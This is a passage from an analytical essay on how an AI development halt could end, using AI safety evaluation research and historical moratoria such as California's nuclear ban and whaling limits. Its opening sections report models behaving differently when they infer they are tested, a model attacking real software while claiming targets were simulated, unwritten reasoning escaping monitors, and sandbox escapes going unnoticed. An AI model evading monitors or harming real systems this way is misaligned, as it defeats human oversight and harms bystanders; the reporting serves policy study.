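- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did *worse* in the tests.

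In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured greatly improved its results if the description was right, and greatly worsened them if it was wrong. That may explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark. Peralice's work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so it deserves less weight than the OpenAI study. Still, both suggest that a score depends partly on how the model interprets the test. A regulator couldn't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the score can be too high or too low.

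A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models and advise testers to count such behaviour as an alignment failure even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

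### Watching models in use

If tests before release cannot show that a system is safe, a regulator might instead accept close supervision after release. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

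According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models tested was on problems that would take about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning does not reveal the steps it never writes down.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost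 every escape that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Each new generation of models has been harder to monitor than the last. A halt might let the people who build monitors catch up with existing models, but the exit criterion concerns the next ones.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found a similar limit when it reviewed Anthropic's case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was that this was correct, but they attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or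 training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

That verdict supports using the models of mid-2026, but it would not help a regulator much in deciding whether to lift a halt. Lifting a halt lets developers build more capable systems, and the main reason for METR's reassurance would no longer apply.

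OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

### Evidence that only the halted systems could supply

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the pause would last until there is a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, but no one would be allowed to build one. Researchers would have to use weaker systems to infer how a superintelligence would behave. This is reasonable if behaviour changes gradually as capability grows, but unreliable if it changes suddenly.

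Anthropic's *Risk Report* has the same structure on a smaller scale. It relies partly on experience with earlier models to conclude that hidden misalignment is unlikely, but it also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Peralice saw a small example of such a change. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice had published a finding that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. The finding was accurate for the models then available but did not hold for Fable 5.2.

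Other industries deal with circularity by proceeding in stages. A drug company tests a new compound on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on thousands of patients, and each stage supplies evidence about the next. PauseAI would let regulators approve training runs that resemble such stages, but only "if we can assure their safety". That condition is partly circular too. If researchers could already assure the safety of a larger model, they would have much of what they needed to end the halt, and if they couldn't, they would not get permission to train it. Staged approval works only when the standard for a small experimental step is lower than the standard for ending the halt, so somebody has to accept some risk before the evidence is available.

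The risk of training a more capable model depends on the size of the step. Researchers would probably learn something at modest risk from a model trained with 20 percent more compute than its predecessor, kept inside one building and never released. The last step to superintelligence may be too large to divide into steps this small.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international regime that only has to stop everybody is easier to design than one that must also permit safety research and decide when to let development continue. Governments could start with the simpler regime and work out the rest later, but Carlsmith warns that the question of approval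 might become urgent quite quickly if they cannot sustain a complete halt for long.

### Vague terms and missing agreement

"Broad scientific consensus" could mean that 60 percent of machine-learning researchers answer yes in a survey, or that almost no prominent expert objects. The two could be decades apart. A law could name a panel, the question it must answer and the majority required, and people could then argue about whether the panel was right, which is an ordinary political argument. Without such details, a regulator who ended the halt anyway would take all the blame if things went wrong. (Vagueness can also do the opposite, and let a government that dislikes the halt announce a consensus on thin evidence.)

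A more specific threshold helps only as far as people can measure what it refers to. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Even with unusual access and almost four months of hindsight, the expert team did not give a plain yes or no. The same *Risk Report* records that Anthropic had updated its threshold for this risk, so a criterion can also change while people are trying to apply it.

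Cotra thinks the current enthusiasm for outside auditors is premature. In her view, companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, an exit criterion written today would have to depend on things that nobody yet knows how to measure.

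Agreement can also fail when the terms are clear and everyone has the same evidence. Suppose a law requires 90 percent of a scientific panel to approve ending a pause, and 15 percent of its members accept Yampolskiy's view that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Better test results would not change their votes, because they object to developing advanced AI at all. A 70 percent threshold could be met, but development would then resume over the objections of people who might be right.

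Secrecy is more often the obstacle between governments. Carlsmith expects it would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, for several countries to evaluate a system together and approve further development without sharing algorithms and other sensitive information. A government that refused to share this information would leave its rivals unable to verify that its system was safe, but sharing it would help them build a similar one. Each government might want the halt to end and still prefer continuing it to either outcome.

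### How long a risk criterion would take

A regulator might prefer a number, such as a risk of catastrophe below 1 percent. A simple model shows how much then depends on things that nobody knows. Let p0 be the risk if development resumed on the first day of the halt, and f the residual risk that would remain however long researchers worked. Suppose that research removes the rest at a constant rate r. After t years the risk is

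f + (p0 − f)e^(−rt)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. If the risk starts at 50 percent, there is no residual risk, and r is 0.10, the risk halves about every seven years and takes 39 years to fall to 1 percent. If r is 0.02, it halves about every 35 years and takes 196 years to reach 1 percent. With a residual risk of 2 percent, the 1 percent criterion is never met for either value of r.

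| Criterion | f = 0, r = 0.10 | f = 0, r = 0.02 | f = 2%, r = 0.10 | f = 2%, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 years | 80 years | 18 years | 90 years |
| 5% | 23 years | 115 years | 28 years | 139 years |
| 1% | 39 years | 196 years | Never | Never |
| 0.1% | 62 years | 311 years | Never | Never |

The starting risk, which people argue about most, matters less than one might expect. Somebody who puts it at 10 percent instead of 50 would still wait 23 years for the 1 percent criterion at the faster rate. The choice of criterion can matter far more. With a residual risk of 2 percent, a drafter who writes "5 percent" has written a 28-year pause at the faster rate, and one who writes "1 percent" has written a ban. (Whether 5 percent would be an acceptable risk depends on what the delay costs.)

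The assumption of a constant r is crude. Research could slow down once the easy problems are solved, or because the halt prevents the development of systems researchers need to study. It could also go much faster. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could do a large share of alignment research, since human researchers are too few and too slow, and existing models could still do this work if the halt allowed them to keep running. If these models raised r to 0.5, meeting the 1 percent criterion would take just under eight years with no residual risk. With a 2 percent residual risk, the criterion still could never be met.

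The model also assumes the regulator knows the exact risk, which no real regulator would. Cotra writes that it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even over a period of months. If the law required 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 percent, the limits of testing would keep the halt in place, just as a residual risk would. The halt could continue even if the true risk fell to zero, because nobody could show that it had.

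People living under the halt might not learn for a long time whether there was any residual risk. At the slower rate, 40 years of work would reduce the risk to 22.5 percent if there were no residual risk and to 23.6 percent if the residual risk were 2 percent. The exit criterion would eventually be met in the first case but never in the second, and no known method of measurement could distinguish the two.

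## How a temporary halt becomes permanent

A halt can turn into a ban even when its exit criterion can be met, because people still have to decide to lift it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause could do harm. The last is that a moratorium its backers presented as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without ever formally making it permanent.

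### Deadlock

Most of the proposed halts continue by default, so any deadlock among the people who could end one prolongs it, even if their dispute is over something unrelated, such as a budget or a judge.

Suppose five bodies must all approve before frontier training can resume. For an American halt tied to a treaty with China, they might be the House, the Senate, the president, a safety regulator and the Chinese government. They review the halt once a year, and each has a 50 percent chance of approving, regardless of what the others do or what it decided before. The chance that all five approve in the same year is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so the average wait is 32 years. The halt has a 20 percent chance of lasting more than 50 years, even though each body is as likely to approve as to refuse.

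The wait depends heavily on the voting rule. The table keeps the same five bodies, each still voting yes half the time.

| Rule | Chance that the halt ends at the first review | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve in the same year | 1 in 32 | 32 years |
| All five must approve, but each approval stays valid | 1 in 32 | 3.8 years |
| Four of the five must approve | 6 in 32 | 5.3 years |
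| Three of the five must approve | 1 in 2 | 2 years |
| The halt lapses unless all five renew it | 31 in 32 | About 1 year |

Letting approvals remain valid once given alone cuts the mean wait from 32 years to under four. A drafter might still reject this rule, since an approval from the first year rests on evidence that could be out of date by the fourth. Reversing the default rule removes the long wait, but a deadlock then ends the halt even if no one has learned to build the systems safely.

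Real bodies would look at much the same evidence, so their votes would not be independent. If all five always voted alike, the mean wait would be two years. But each body would also tend to repeat its earlier votes. A president who refuses this year will probably refuse next year, and a government that fears exposing its secrets in a joint safety review may refuse for decades.

Strong evidence would shorten the wait a great deal. Under the unanimous rule, the mean wait would be 1.7 years if each body approved 90 percent of the time, compared with 1,024 years if each approved 25 percent of the time. Deadlock is therefore most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about the safety of more capable AI is likely to be for a long time.

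### Unequal blame

If an official lifts the halt and a disaster follows, the public knows whom to blame. While the halt stays in place, some people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured, but nobody can know which of them it would have saved, if any. Economists have long made a similar complaint about drug regulators, who face more anger over a harmful drug they approved than over a useful one they delayed.

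A rough calculation shows how much longer an official could keep a halt in place than society should want. Suppose the official would get 99 times as much blame for a disaster as credit for a successful restart. If we treat the choice as now or never, the official does best by restarting only if the risk is below 1 percent. Suppose also that society would lose nine times as much from a disaster as it would gain from a success, so it should accept any risk below 10 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves about every seven years, as in the earlier example, the official would keep the halt in place for 39 years, whereas society should want only 16.

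These ratios are invented, and many people would reject the one for society. Someone who counts all future generations may think the harm of extinction would be thousands of times greater than the benefit of a successful restart. On that view, the official isn't too cautious and may not be cautious enough.

People who keep a halt in place can also be blamed for doing so. If a rival country were close to building superintelligence, an official who had held back domestic developers would have to justify that decision. Bostrom thinks a pause could also cause a recession, and voters usually blame somebody when that happens.

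A law could protect officials from having to make the decision, for instance by ending the halt automatically once a system passed a specified test. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking dangerous models, so that officials don't make arbitrary or secretive judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving governments the power to block models but replies that contested judgement calls "seem intractable to avoid" while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. The same difficulty would apply to lifting a halt. Someone would have to take responsibility for a disputed judgement, knowing how a mistake in either direction might hurt them.

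### Moving standards

A regulator can start with a sensible test and make it stricter for sensible reasons until no model passes. The test covers the known ways a model can go wrong. While working on those problems, researchers discover others, and the regulator adds them to the test because leaving them out would be negligent. A regulator writing a test in 2023 might well have ignored the possibility that models can tell when they are being tested, but by late 2026 that omission would be hard to defend.

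Suppose the test covers 20 unsolved problems and researchers solve five a year. If they find no new ones, they finish in four years. If each solution reveals 0.8 new problems on average, the total falls by only one a year, and they finish in 20 years. If each solution reveals one new problem, they never finish. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it may well change as the field matures.

A longer test also produces more false alarms. If each part wrongly fails a safe system 2 percent of the time, independently of the other parts, the system has a 67 percent chance of passing a test with 20 parts but only a 13 percent chance of passing one with 100.

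Some advocates of a halt want a very high standard from the beginning. Carlsmith reports that they sometimes ask for formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, and sometimes favour restraint even if the risk is 1 percent or less. He objects that waiting has its own risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which safe superintelligence might help prevent. He would compare the risk that another period of delay removes with the risk it adds. A standard based on this comparison can fall as well as rise. For example, Carlsmith thinks it might make sense to change the standard for approving the next step if projects outside the halt were catching up.

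A pause would be less likely to become permanent if the decision to end it depended on the total risk instead of the number of unsolved problems. A careful risk estimate already includes some allowance for undiscovered problems, so a discovery should raise it only if the problem is worse than researchers expected or if they are finding more problems than they expected. A checklist has no such allowance, so every problem added to it delays the end of the pause.

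In rough terms, Bostrom models a judge who doesn't know how risky an AI system is. The system passes each test with a probability equal to one minus its risk, and the judge revises the risk estimate after every result, so repeated passes lead to an early launch and repeated failures to a long delay. These tests can identify a terrible system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom stresses that their value also depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision. If an official responds to every pass by asking for another test, the tests mostly just delay the launch.

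### Overhang

The Substack essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, compares the overhang to pressure building up in the lower layers of a stack of technologies. When the halt ends, AI "snaps back" towards, but not all the way to, the level it would otherwise have reached.

If usable hardware grows 40 percent a year, an illustrative rate, developers could use about 5.4 times as much computing after a five-year halt as before it, 29 times as much after ten years, and 840 times as much after 20. Without a halt, the 29-fold increase would have come in yearly steps of 40 percent instead of all at once. Better algorithms would make the jump larger.

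Usable hardware keeps building up during a halt, so an official who thinks lifting it is too dangerous this year may find it more dangerous next year and extend it again for the same reason. Safety research reduces the risk, but perhaps not fast enough. Suppose it halves the risk about every seven years, while usable hardware doubles about every two. Waiting then makes a restart more dangerous if each doubling of hardware multiplies the risk by more than about 1.2. The real multiplier could be much lower, particularly if safety methods developed during the halt also work on much larger models, but researchers would struggle to check whether they do before the restart.

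Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run (the first and usually longest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay.

A halt that also covers chips would limit the overhang. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. If such a ban slowed the growth of usable hardware from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold a year, hardware would grow 2.6-fold in ten years instead of 29-fold. This would be a good answer to the hardware problem, but felipecalerof thinks the drawbacks would be very large. Governments would have to prevent companies from building chip factories, which also supply products unrelated to frontier AI, and restrict what academics and start-ups can study.

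Governments could instead lift the halt gradually. If, after a ten-year halt, they let the legal limit on computing double each year while usable hardware kept growing 1.4-fold a year, the limit would catch up with the hardware after a little over nine years. This would avoid a 29-fold jump, but developers would face restrictions for almost 20 years, and each annual increase would still be larger than without a halt. felipecalerof would avoid much of this by letting the limit rise slowly from the start.

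Growth could also slow on its own as chips approach physical limits and researchers run out of better algorithms to find. The overhang would then stop growing, so another year of waiting would no longer make the eventual jump larger.

### New supporters

People who had no part in starting a halt may come to depend on it. It might protect the jobs of translators and programmers, and the company selling the best permitted model would not have to worry about a rival training a better one. Others may believe that creating minds more capable than human ones is wrong in itself. All of these supporters could still want the halt to continue after safety researchers have succeeded.

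Voters can legitimately prefer secure jobs to faster growth, but the exit criterion then no longer determines when the halt ends. If five bodies must agree to end the halt, its new supporters would need to persuade only one to refuse, and they could do so by arguing about safety even if their real concern was employment.

People who benefit from a restriction often manage to keep it because those who lose from it are scattered and hardly notice the loss. But an AI halt would at first be opposed by the companies that want to build frontier AI, which are wealthy and know exactly what they are losing. The early years should therefore be the easiest time to end a halt. Ten years later, some of those companies may have closed or moved into permitted work, and the start-ups that would have campaigned alongside them won't exist.

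Separate policies for separate problems could make it easier for new supporters to accept an end to the halt. felipecalerof proposes taxing and capping the computing that companies use for AI research to address catastrophic risks, and taxing the use of the most capable systems to address mass unemployment. The tax on use could remain after the research cap was lifted. Some workers would probably still prefer the halt, because a tax only slows the replacement of their jobs.

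A long halt might also produce a movement to end it. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from superintelligence arriving early, though he warns that their stated preferences need not match their interests. They could push harder for a restart as the years passed if they believed AI would help them.

### Lost momentum

AI development might not resume after governments lift a halt. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI advances through growing investment and Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. In its account, investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment, so if a halt breaks the momentum, investors will leave and only Moore's law will drive progress. The post concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long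 slump in funding and interest, and that accepting a moderate existential risk now is better than never building superintelligence.

AI funding has collapsed before and recovered. The British government cut support after James Lighthill's critical report of 1973, then started the large Alvey programme ten years later, partly in response to Japanese plans. American funding also shrank in the 1970s and returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. That boom ended in the late 1980s, and neural networks did not attract large investment until the 2010s. The revival owed much to AlexNet, a network that a Toronto team trained in 2012 on two graphics cards made for video games. It was possible because small groups had maintained the relevant skills and the video game industry had paid for the hardware's development.

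Those slumps support wolajacy's claim that a restart could be slow, but not the fear that it would never come. They are also imperfect comparisons. Investors left in the 1970s and 1980s because AI had disappointed them, whereas a halt would interrupt products that people already pay for, so investors would have more reason to return. But a strict halt would ban even the low-budget research that was legal during the earlier slumps, and frontier training now needs huge data centres and people who know how to run them. OpenAI could restart after four weeks because its staff and computers were still there, which may not be true of any company after 15 years.

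Lost momentum is more likely to add years to a halt than to make it permanent, because Moore's law alone would make up for a large fall in investment. If the cost of computing keeps falling at close to the historical rate, a dollar will buy about 29 times as much computing after ten years. A developer with a tenth of today's budget could then train with almost three times as much computing as today. Lost momentum would prevent a restart only if the halt also damaged chip-making, or if investors stayed away for decades from a technology that was becoming cheaper every year.

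## What happened to earlier moratoria

Governments and scientists have declared temporary halts to other activities, from whaling to genetic engineering, and some of those halts remain in force decades later. Barnett relied on this history when he warned about an indefinite AI pause. He divided moratoria into those that end quickly and those that governments later turn into indefinite bans. His examples left out three moratoria that closely resemble the AI proposals, in California, in Wisconsin and at the International Whaling Commission. Ending each halt depended on a condition that proved very hard to meet.

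### California's wait for a waste repository

Nuclear reactors produce spent fuel that stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. In 1976, California's legislature barred the state's Energy Commission from approving new nuclear plants until there was "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The commission must formally find that such a method exists, and a federal agency must have approved it. The law exempted certain plants, including Diablo Canyon, which still runs.

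According to *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1983), the ban continues for another 100 legislative days after the commission makes its finding, and either house can reject the finding during that time. If one does, the commission can reaffirm it, and the legislature then has a further 100 days to overrule the commission by statute. The moratorium would end if the legislature did nothing at this last stage, whereas it continues if the federal agency or the commission fails to act.

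Legislators wrote the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976. Proposition 15 would have made California judge whether a disposal method was safe. The law instead leaves that question to the federal government and requires only that an approved method exist. This may have looked like a fairly easy condition to meet at the time.

Two utilities challenged the law in court. The justices held that a state could not stop nuclear construction for safety reasons, because Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government. But they accepted California's explanation that its concern was economic, since without a permanent place for the waste, storage pools would fill up and reactors might have to close. The justices declined to look for the legislature's true motive, partly because legislators often vote for the same statute for different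 reasons. Anyone who asks whether the supporters of an AI halt want it to end faces the same difficulty.

Fifty years later, the condition is still unmet, because neither the commission nor the federal regulator has found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists. The federal government was supposed to start taking spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository. The programme ran into technical, legal and managerial trouble, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). Politics has been at least as large an obstacle as engineering. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, whereas Nevada's politicians fought Yucca Mountain until the federal government stopped funding it. Finland's repository can't satisfy California's law, which requires approval from an American agency, and no one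 in California has the power to get a repository built and approved in the US.

The moratorium came under pressure again in 2026 from a bill to allow reactor designs that the federal government has licensed since 2005. The bill lost that provision in April and became a requirement for a study, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law on 30 September. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) gives the Energy Commission until January 2028 to assess advanced nuclear power and recommend changes to state law, including to the moratorium. Lisa Calderon, who wrote the bill, complained that state agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 energy modelling because of the moratorium. If she was right, the moratorium had also discouraged the state from studying the moratorium's drawbacks.

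Repealing California's nuclear moratorium might not change much. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quotes Ralph Cavanagh, a lawyer who helped defend the law in 1983, as saying that no California utility or independent power producer had "the slightest interest" in building such costly and inflexible plants. Cavanagh is hardly neutral, and Southern California Edison, one of the state's largest utilities, supported the study. But reactors are also expensive in states that allow them, so it is hard to know how many plants the moratorium has prevented.

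### Wisconsin's search for a clean mine

Many copper and zinc deposits contain sulfide minerals. Rock from these deposits can produce acid when miners expose it to air and water, and the acid carries heavy metals into rivers. Wisconsin's legislature responded in 1998 with a moratorium on such mining, which passed by 29 votes to 3 in one house and 91 to 6 in the other, according to the Sierra Club's *History and background*.

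*1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (Wisconsin Legislature, 1998) barred the state's Department of Natural Resources from permitting a sulfide mine until the applicant had identified a similar operation in the United States or Canada that had run for ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for ten years without polluting. Each example had to be in rock capable of producing acid, and somebody still had to be liable for any contamination. "Pollution" meant a violation of environmental law established in a legal proceeding. An operator who accepted a fine to settle a case counted as a polluter even without admitting wrongdoing.

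This criterion is much more precise than "broad scientific consensus", but people still disagreed about what it meant. The department decided that an applicant could use one mine for the operating test and another for the closure test. Citizen groups and some legislators petitioned for a rule requiring one mine for both tests, in an environment like Wisconsin's. The state's Natural Resources Board unanimously refused in December 1999. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171* reports that many speakers conceded that the law as passed did not clearly achieve its aim and wanted the board to fix it. Legislators had already voted down a requirement for similar geology several times.

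Only one company, Nicolet Minerals, got far with the test. It wanted to dig a zinc and copper mine near the town of Crandon, and in January 1999 it submitted three example mines, in California, Arizona and the Canadian Arctic. More than three years later, the department rejected the Arizona mine, Sacaton. The department had no reason to believe that Sacaton had polluted anything, but said there was "simply not enough information from which to draw any conclusion" about the years after closure. Sacaton had closed in 1984, 14 years before the law gave anyone a reason to collect that information. The department never made a final ruling on the other two mines, because two Native American tribes bought the Crandon site in 2003 and ended the project.

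Opponents of mining said no mine could have passed. The Sierra Club quoted Robert Moran, a geochemist, who knew of no sulfide mine anywhere that had met the criteria "without degrading the original water quality, long term". His standard was stricter than the law's, since a mine can make water worse without breaking a rule. Supporters of repeal cited the Flambeau mine in northern Wisconsin. As LexBlog noted in 2017, it had operated only from about 1993 to 1997, and later monitoring found elevated copper. Because it operated so briefly, it could have satisfied only the closure test, even with a spotless record.

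Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the moratorium as a legislator, signed its repeal in December 2017, saying that technology had improved and the risk of pollution had fallen. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017) reported that regulators had never made a final determination that any applicant satisfied the law, which led critics to call it a de facto ban. Walker may have been right about the technology, but the law's tests could not have confirmed that quickly, and the legislature removed them instead of waiting. A mine that opened with better methods in 2010 could not have passed the operating test before 2020, and it would have had to close and stay clean for another ten years to pass the closure test.

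Democrats tried to restore the law with *Senate Bill 623* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2025), which failed in March 2026. Eight months later, the US Forest Service gave a company preliminary approval to drill 25 exploratory holes for copper and gold in a national forest (*Mining Company Wants to Drill 25 Holes in Wisconsin National Forest*, Kaeding, 2026). Nearly nine years after the repeal, the company is still trying to find out what is in the ground.

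### The whaling review that was due by 1990

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1986 season. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* committed the members to keep the decision under review, assess its effects "by 1990 at the latest", and then consider other limits. But the zero limits had no expiry date, so they would continue if the members failed to agree.

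The California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010) explains that agreement is difficult because any change to the limits needs a three-quarters majority. The moratorium needed the same majority, which made it hard to impose on whalers, and it passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Since then, the rule has made the moratorium hard to lift.

The commission's account, *The 'moratorium'*, gives two main reasons for the 1982 vote. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to agree on catch limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could settle the first problem but not the second.

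Research largely settled the first. The commission's Scientific Committee designed a procedure that calculates a safe catch from survey results and past catches, and tested it in computer simulations. The work ran past the 1990 deadline. The committee recommended the procedure unanimously, and its chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 when the governments would not adopt it. They accepted it a year later, in *Resolution 1994-5* (International Whaling Commission, 1994).

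By then members had decided not to consider raising the limits until they had completed several other tasks, including a system of inspectors and observers, according to the commission's *Annual Report 1999*. This was reasonable, since Russian scientists had recently revealed that the Soviet fleet had secretly killed well over 100,000 whales, and a good formula is useless if whalers lie about their catches. But the negotiations collapsed in 2006 after 12 years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Governments that opposed all whaling had little reason to complete an inspection system whose main effect would be to let whaling resume.

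Other governments never accepted the halt or later left it. The whaling convention allows members to opt out of a decision by objecting in time. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018) recounts that Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, although Japan later withdrew its objection. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that lets it hunt. Japan left in 2019, after losing a vote on commercial whaling by 41 to 27. It needed 51 of those 68 votes to win.

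In October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda tried to revive commercial whaling but withdrew its proposal on the last day of the International Whaling Commission's meeting, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). The whaling moratorium looks permanent for the governments that keep it, but Norway, Iceland and Japan have all resumed hunting whales.

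### Two halts on biology that ended

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about bacteria carrying new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour viruses. The deferral was voluntary and was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the organisms spreading.

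About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They ranked the experiments by estimated risk, although they could not say how dangerous they actually were, and matched each level with precautions, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed facilities. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Most work could then resume, but the experiments judged most dangerous stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

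This was possible because the original request allowed the halt to end when either condition was met. If the scientists had required a reliable estimate of the hazards first, the halt would probably have lasted years longer, because they had stopped many of the experiments that could supply that estimate.

A second halt came in July 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped such experiments for three months and later extended the moratorium. A board of local residents, none of them experts in the field, heard evidence from both sides and recommended allowing the research with extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977, so the extended moratorium ended without becoming a ban.

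Gain-of-function research has had a less settled history. The term covers experiments that give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some of this work, but it lasted a year. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. The halt was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

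Drafting that policy took three years and involved a commissioned study of risks and benefits, public meetings and advice from a federal biosecurity board. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the halt, and a government panel began to review the riskiest proposals before funding. Officials had agreed on who should weigh each project's dangers against its benefits, though nobody had shown that the research was safe. Critics thought the new system was too weak, partly because the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years.

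The debate resumed after the Covid-19 pandemic. The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, before it had fully taken effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. As with the first suspension, the exit criterion is that the government finish writing a policy.

### Germany's three months

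Three days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium that suspended a recent decision to keep Germany's reactors running longer. The authorities ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down during a safety review, and an eighth was already offline. Unlike the halts in California and Wisconsin, the moratorium would expire automatically.

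In May, the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission, whose members included clergy, academics and politicians, advised closing them all within a decade anyway. Parliament voted overwhelmingly for a phase-out at the end of June. None of the reactors that had stopped in March ever restarted. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, and the country has had no working nuclear power plant since.

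Barnett cites Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium as a temporary halt that became permanent, and it appears to be the clearest example. But the moratorium also returned Merkel to a policy that much of the public had wanted all along. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, with closures expected by the early 2020s, and Merkel had postponed them only in the autumn of 2010. The legal basis for the halt mattered little. When a court in the state of Hesse ruled in 2013 that the order closing two reactors there had been unlawful, they had already shut for good.

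### The cases compared

The table gives the terms of each halt and its outcome.

| Halt | Exit criterion | Who judged | Default rule | Outcome | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants, California, 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of waste | State Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | Halt continues | Condition never met | In force; study due by 2028 |
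| Sulfide mining, Wisconsin, 1998 | Clean examples, ten years operating and ten years closed | Department of Natural Resources, then an administrative judge | Halt continues | No applicant finally passed; repealed in 2017 | Bill to restore it failed in March |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Review by 1990, then new catch limits | Member governments, by three-quarters majority | Halt continues | Formula agreed, limits still zero | In force, with Norway and Iceland exempt and Japan gone |
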